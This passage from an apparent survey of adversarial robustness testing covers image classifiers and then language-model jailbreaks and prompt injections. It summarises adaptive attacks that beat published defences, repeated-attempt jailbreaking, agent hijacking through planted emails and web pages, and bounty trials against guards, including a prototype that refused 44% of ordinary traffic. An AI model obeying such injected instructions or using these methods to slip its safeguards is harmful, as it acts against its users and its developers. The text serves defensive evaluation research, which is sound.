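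They also see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, except as a bare minimum. This is right if the designer claims that nobody can beat the defence within a certain budget. But a company facing the phishers Apruzzese and colleagues studied, who mostly guessed, may still want to know how many a detector would stop. It should report that result as performance against unaware attackers, since it is weak evidence of what happens once they learn about the detector.

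### A fixed set of attacks

Some designers lack the skill or the motivation to build a good attack against their own work. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs two gradient attacks that choose their own step sizes, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification, and an attack that only sends queries to the classifier. The settings are the same for every classifier, so designers cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly.

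A picture counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on 40 pictures out of 100, and 20 of those pictures are the same for both. Accuracy would be 60% under either attack alone and 40% under the two combined. Combining different attacks also protects against gradient masking, because one of them only sends queries and needs no gradient. In the original tests, some of the attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well.

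*Auto-ART* (2026) counts more than 50 defences in those tests and calls the method the "gold standard". RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which makes results from different teams comparable. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and it also listed the lowest accuracy anyone had measured for each. If AutoAttack overrates a defence, the listed accuracy can therefore be corrected when someone finds a better attack.

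A fixed test is weak for the reason Tramèr and colleagues described: it does not adapt to the defence. Designers can also tune a defence against it, either on purpose or by discarding every version that scores badly. Scionis and colleagues found that other sets of attacks could do more damage than AutoAttack, at least when they limited straight-line distance. The RobustBench ranking also leaves out ordinary networks, so a designer who relies on it alone would not see how much accuracy the defended models lose by comparison. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinary networks and finds that the newest defended models have come closer to their accuracy on unaltered pictures, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on harder collections.

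Even well-known attacks can contain programming faults. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) divides failures into those caused by the defence, such as masked gradients, and those caused by the way the attack runs. For example, many attacks change a picture step by step and return the last version, so the test counts the attack as a failure if only an earlier version fooled the classifier. The standard gradient attack had this fault in the four most widely used software libraries for such tests. A simple indicator detects it by recording whether any earlier version succeeded. AutoAttack had a related problem, which distorted results when testers used its pictures against a different classifier.

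Indicators like this one identify which part of the attack to repair, while a strange-looking curve shows only that something is wrong. But *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that many tests still use mismatched models, unverified programs and unequal amounts of computation. Its benchmark, AttackBench, runs gradient attacks under equal conditions and ranks the available programs by how close they come to the best possible attack.

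### The same mistakes with language models

Defenders of language models face prompt injections as well as jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for the user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that tests of defences against both had become worse than tests of picture classifiers a decade earlier. Designers were reusing fixed lists of old attacks, or running general-purpose attack programs with little computation and without adapting them to the defence.

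Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere re-tested twelve published defences. They used gradient attacks, a language model trained by trial and error to write attacks, a program that repeatedly varied attacks and kept the most promising, and a contest with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. The original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

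Defences of every type failed:

- Two relied on wording or arranging the model's instructions more carefully. A fixed list of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and the adapted attack more than 95%.
- One trained the model on examples of prompt injections. Its success rate went from 2% on the fixed list to 96%.
- Four were separate classifiers that screened for attacks. The adapted attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth.
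- One ran the model twice and compared its behaviour, which relied on attackers not knowing about the hidden second run. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

The result for training on known attacks suggests that the rapid response method of Peng and colleagues would also do worse against an attacker who studies the updated guard, although Nasr and colleagues did not test that method. A developer who keeps updating the guard would give such an attacker less time.

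A program that needs little computing usually beats any human at attacking picture classifiers, but people can still beat programs at attacking language models. On a selected subset of the language model tests, the search program succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants, taken together, 100%. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people had a chance to find each weakness. Still, the result means that no automatic test for language models is yet as dependable as AutoAttack is for pictures. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, and to make it easy for others to try.

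Tests of language models can also overstate how well an attack works. A picture classifier's answer is plainly right or wrong, but whether a language model's answer is harmful is a matter of judgment, which testers often leave to another classifier. An attack program may end up fooling that classifier instead of the defended model. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

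Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much effort it took to break each defence. In their view, a defence does not offer real security if an attacker can break it with a day's work on a cluster of processors. The tests used different tasks, so their success rates cannot be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues accept that screening classifiers are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, so a developer could reasonably deploy one that an expert can beat, provided no other part of the system relies on it to stop every attack.

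## How are language models tested by simulated attack today?

Developers need to know how much effort it takes to break a defence, not only whether it can be broken, because one that an amateur can break in ten minutes is much worse than one that takes an expert a month. For spam filters, Biggio and colleagues measured the attacker's effort by the number of words changed. This measure is of little use for chatbots, because a person can completely reword a harmful request and still be asking for the same thing. Testers of language models instead measure effort in attempts, preparatory queries, hours of work or computing costs.

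Some attackers are limited by how many attempts they can make, and others by how many queries they can use to prepare. Someone who wants an email assistant to leak strangers' data can test thousands of messages on their own account, then send each victim a single email. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot makes every attempt on the target, where the developer may notice.

### Success over repeated attempts

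Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it refuses 100 times in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers use the term "attack success rate" for both the share of attempts that succeed (2%) and the share of goals that the attacker reaches within 100 attempts (87%).

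The calculation changes if some requests are harder than others. In the table, single attempts succeed 2% of the time against each of two models. The first model has the same success rate on every request, while the second has a rate of 4% on half of the requests and 0% on the rest.

| Attempts per request | Requests broken, equal weakness | Requests broken, unequal weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
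| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

Subtracting each figure from 100% gives the share of requests that the model withstood. Plotting that share against the number of attempts gives a security evaluation curve. A test with one attempt per request gives only the curve's first point, where the two models look the same.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured such curves for several commercial models in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They took 159 harmful requests from a public collection and sent each one repeatedly, with small random alterations that left it readable, until the model gave a harmful answer or they had made 10,000 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when they sent each one once, unaltered. With alterations, they got harmful answers to 41% of the requests within 100 attempts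 and 78% within 10,000.

If every request had the same independent chance per attempt, breaking 41% in 100 attempts would imply a chance of about 0.5%, and more than 99% of the requests would fall within 1,000 attempts. The measured curve rises far more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law,

−ln(S) = a × N^(−b),

where S is the success rate after N attempts, and a and b are constants for each model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts then roughly halves −ln(S), and the success rate goes from 41% at 100 attempts to 62% at 1,000, 78% at 10,000 and 88% at 100,000.

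A developer can use the power law to test with fewer attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the attack success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable, so a developer who relies on them may underestimate the danger for those models.

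The curve flattens because requests differ in difficulty. Attackers break the easy ones early, so later attempts go to the hard ones. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one took and found correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between the rankings for most pairs of models. A developer who wants a low success rate can therefore get one by testing on hard requests.

Researchers dispute whether the success rate follows a power law in the number of attempts. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), averaging over requests with different success rates is a well-known source of power laws, but the measured curves do not follow one cleanly. Other researchers had reported that the success rate eventually rises faster than a power law, which *Escaping Alignment* finds consistent with an effect of small test sets. Any finite list contains a hardest request, and once attackers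 make enough attempts to break even that one, the remaining failures disappear quickly. The data are also harder to interpret because Hughes and colleagues sent attempts in batches of 60 and stopped after a success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) acknowledges that its description of these attempts as independent was therefore not fully correct.

Real attackers will do better or worse than the curve shows. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than one who alters the request at random, and one whose account the developer closes after twenty suspicious messages will never reach 10,000 attempts. But many attackers would not need that many, because 100 attempts per request were enough to get GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to comply with half of the requests, at a cost of $9.

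### Grading the answers

Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make mistakes. If an automatic grader marks one harmless answer in a thousand as harmful, there is a 63% chance that it will record at least one false success in 1,000 attempts on a request. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every answer that their grader had flagged. But their program stopped working on a request once an answer was flagged, so each false alarm cut a run short. This made the curves for two models level off at high numbers of attempts, as if more attempts would not have helped.

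Checking only for phrases of refusal can greatly overstate how often an attack succeeds. In experiments in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating harmful requests unchanged appeared to succeed 100% of the time according to this check, but 50% when a language model judged the answers and 42% in an informal manual review.

In the same work, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. This can happen even with a perfect grader. Suppose attack A always works on 30% of requests and never on the others, while attack B has a 5% chance of working on each attempt at any request. A is six times as successful as B with one attempt per request, but B overtakes it at the seventh. The curves cross, as they did for the two settings of the poisoned intrusion detector.

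### Hijacking agents

A prompt injection can do more harm when the model is an agent that can send email or run programs, because the agent may then act against its user. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST and since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of such attacks in January 2025.

The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces developed at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the agent carries out an ordinary task for its user and comes across text containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's standard attacks.

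The US team worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks using some of the user tasks in one simulated workplace, then tested them on tasks it had set aside. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's environment. As in cross-validation, the team tested on separate tasks because an attack would look stronger than it is if tested on the tasks it was fitted to.

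The team also repeated five of the attacker's tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, practically every attack would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The lower rate suggests that attacks on some combinations of tasks failed nearly every time, like those using the hard requests in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues.

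The average also combines tasks of very different severity. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's largest files and demand a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, since a low success rate for stealing files may be more serious than a high one for sending a harmless email.

CAISI later helped analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They hijacked every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. This result alone is weak evidence about any one model's security, because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a model would still have an 85% chance of being hijacked at least once.

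The models varied sharply in how many attacks succeeded against them, and the more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most secure models were particularly likely to work on less secure ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester with limited time could therefore learn more by developing attacks against a highly secure model and then trying them on others.

### An adversary model for Gemini

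Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models are the closest to the 2014 procedure. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) start from a full adversary model in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The attacker's goal is to make the agent send out the user's private data, such as a passport number. The attacker can plant text in an email or calendar entry that the agent will read, but can't write the user's own messages. The attacker may know roughly what the user will ask for, but not the private data. One version of the attacker sees only the model's answers, and another also sees the probability the model assigns to each answer.

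Shi and colleagues wrote 2,000 artificial conversations between a user and the agent, each with different private data, and divided them into sets for developing and testing attacks. The attacking program develops a single text on the first set. Its score is the share of unseen conversations in which that text extracts the private data. This simulates an attacker who writes one message and sends it to many people.

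At least one of three attack programs had a success rate above 70% in every scenario against Gemini 2.0 without defences, and building a highly successful attack text cost less than $10. Shi and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks and tested it again. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each attack succeeded.

| Simulated attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
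|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the text, sees only answers | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Rewords the text, sees probabilities | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Adds random text, sees probabilities | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average attack success rate over the six cases fell by about 47 points. But a real attacker would choose the best attack, and in the calendar scenario the best attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time. The training data had included email tools but not calendar tools, which may explain why the defence worked so poorly there.

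The attack program with access only to the model's answers outperformed the two with access to more information. By the standards used to test image classifiers, this is a warning sign, because extra information should never make an attack weaker. Those two programs evidently used it poorly, so an attacker with the same access might do more damage than the table suggests.

Shi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attack texts developed against Gemini 2.0. These had succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and succeeded 18% of the time on the new one. Shi and colleagues write that, without further adaptive attacks, they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

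For eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as attacks developed without the defence in 16 of 24 comparisons. They did worse in the other eight comparisons, probably because the defence gave the attacking program poor feedback without making the model much safer, much as a masked gradient does. The defender should therefore run both kinds of attack and judge the defence by the more successful one.

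The best defence they tried was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, that the model must not reveal private information. In the calendar scenario it reduced the attack's success rate to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0, and to 6.2% when combined with the training for Gemini 2.5. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want the agent to share private information with someone they trust. The 6.2% is also the success rate of a single message, so an attacker who sent it to 1,000 people whose agents behaved like the test model would expect about 62 successes.

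These figures are for the model without the other protections Google adds to its products, and for an agent that always reads the attacker's text. An attack on the finished product should therefore succeed less often.

### Paying experts to break a guard

People still find attacks that programs miss, so developers also pay people to look for such attacks, and measure the strength of the test in hours. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report on a large trial of guards that Anthropic had trained to block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

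Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a protected model, and 183 took an active part. It gave them ten forbidden questions, told them how the system was built, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and the participants' own estimates to calculate that the participants spent about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. No report answered more than five questions in full detail, and no participant answered more than six that fully across all their reports.

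The 4,720 hours were a less demanding test than the total suggests, because they were spread across 183 active participants at about 26 hours each. People working for that long will mostly repeat the same early steps, while one team working for all 4,720 hours could build on its own discoveries. The payment rules also gave participants no reason to get answers with more than half the detail. Some found it easier to exploit the grader, by asking more innocent questions or getting very long answers that happened to contain the expected phrases.

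The guard was also too strict for practical use, refusing about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that refused only 0.38% more traffic than the unguarded model and blocked over 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks. But the participants had attacked only the prototype, so their attempts do not show how well the later version would resist human attackers.

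Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to relate the results to actual danger. If making a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, which makes the defence look stronger. If a technique that works for one step usually works for the next, the chance of getting every answer could be much closer to 60%. They call the model illustrative and acknowledge that it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult.

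### Counting vulnerabilities per query

A year later, Anthropic tested four versions of its guards with the same general method (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The researchers used eight questions and called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. To allow for different amounts of testing, they divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries.

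| Guard | Queries by participants | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The last-generation system was similar in design to the one that had withstood attack in 2025, but its thresholds were loose enough for practical use. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for it, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. The earlier prototype had seemed strong partly because it refused requests so readily.

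The production version had the lowest rate, although participants had spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. The evidence that it is more secure is weak, because they found only one vulnerability. If it were no better than the last generation, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as either of the middle two, they would have found one or none almost half the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, but one clever participant can find several vulnerabilities, so the true uncertainty is larger.

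Whether a test finds a universal jailbreak depends partly on the attackers' resources. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the third guard in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with a great deal of effort and automated tools. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the programme changed its questions and payments between versions and the guards protected different models.

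The savings in computing are clearer, since the production version needs 3.5% of the computing that the last-generation guard used. In a trial on a month of real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues had set each guard's threshold to give a refusal rate of about 0.1% on a public collection of conversations. Biggio and colleagues took the same precaution when they compared spam filters only at low false positive rates. Without it, a developer could make a guard look stronger by having it refuse more.

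### An attacker that never stops

OpenAI has automated more of this testing. Its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, reads web pages and acts on its user's behalf, so any page it reads can contain a prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by trial and error to write such attacks. The attacking model can test a draft on a simulation of the agent, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and improve the draft before committing to it.

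OpenAI does not show that reasoning to users, so the simulated attacker knows more than a real one would. The company hopes this advantage will let it find weaknesses before real attackers do. In one example, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an email written by the attacking model caused it to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI says the model also found strategies that had not come up in its own human red-teaming or in reports from outsiders.

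When the attacking model finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and adjusts the surrounding safeguards. This is the proactive cycle of Biggio and colleagues, with a program simulating the attacker. The company also uses techniques it has observed in real attacks, which makes the cycle partly reactive.

The account gives no success rate before or after any of these updates, and no figure for how much computing the attacking model used. It is good evidence that the method finds weaknesses, but it does not show how many remain. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

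### What official bodies ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for the most powerful ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. The Act itself sets no minimum number of attempts or hours, so a developer could conduct and document a test too weak to find much. The quality of the evidence depends on what the developer and the regulator accept as the state of the art.

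US guidance on agents consists mostly of advice. In the 2025 report on its hijacking tests, CAISI recommended keeping shared tests up to date, adapting attacks to the system under test, reporting results task by task, and measuring success over several attempts. In January 2026 it was still collecting methods, and published a request for information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents (CAISI, 2026). NIST's draft taxonomy gives testers common names for the attackers they simulate, but doesn't specify how many attempts to allow when comparing two systems.

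### Beside the 2014 procedure

Much of Biggio and colleagues' procedure still applies to free text. Testers choose an attacker to simulate, build attacks, try them on cases they have set aside, and check how a defence affects ordinary users. The main change is in how they create the manipulated items. The designer of a spam filter could calculate the best change to a message, but nobody can do this for a language model, so every result depends on how well and how long people or programs searched for attacks.

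Reporting the effort is therefore more important than it was in 2014, but testers do it in different ways.

| Test | Measure of the attacker's effort | Effort at which testers report results |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | attempts per request | from 1 to 10,000 |
| CAISI's repeated hijacking attempts | attempts per attack | 1 and 25 |
| Shi and colleagues | queries used to prepare the attack | the number behind each program's best result |
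| Sharma and colleagues | hours of work | one total |
| Cunningham and colleagues | queries and hours | one total for each guard |
| OpenAI's automated attacker | none given | none |

Only Hughes and colleagues give something close to a full security evaluation curve. The others give one or two points on such a curve, in units that cannot be converted into one another. For example, a contestant may send ten queries in an hour, or several thousand if they have written a program to send them.

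The adversary model is often incomplete too. Shi and colleagues state their attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, but a contest that invites anyone to try anything leaves all three to the participants. Participants may think of attacks that the organisers would not, but a low success rate may only mean that more capable attackers did not take part.

Developers could fill some of these gaps with records they already have. Hughes and colleagues estimated their whole curve from one set of recorded attempts, without rerunning the experiment for each number of attempts. A developer who has logged 198,000 queries could plot how many vulnerabilities participants had found after each thousand queries or each hundred hours, which would show whether discoveries were slowing when the money ran out.
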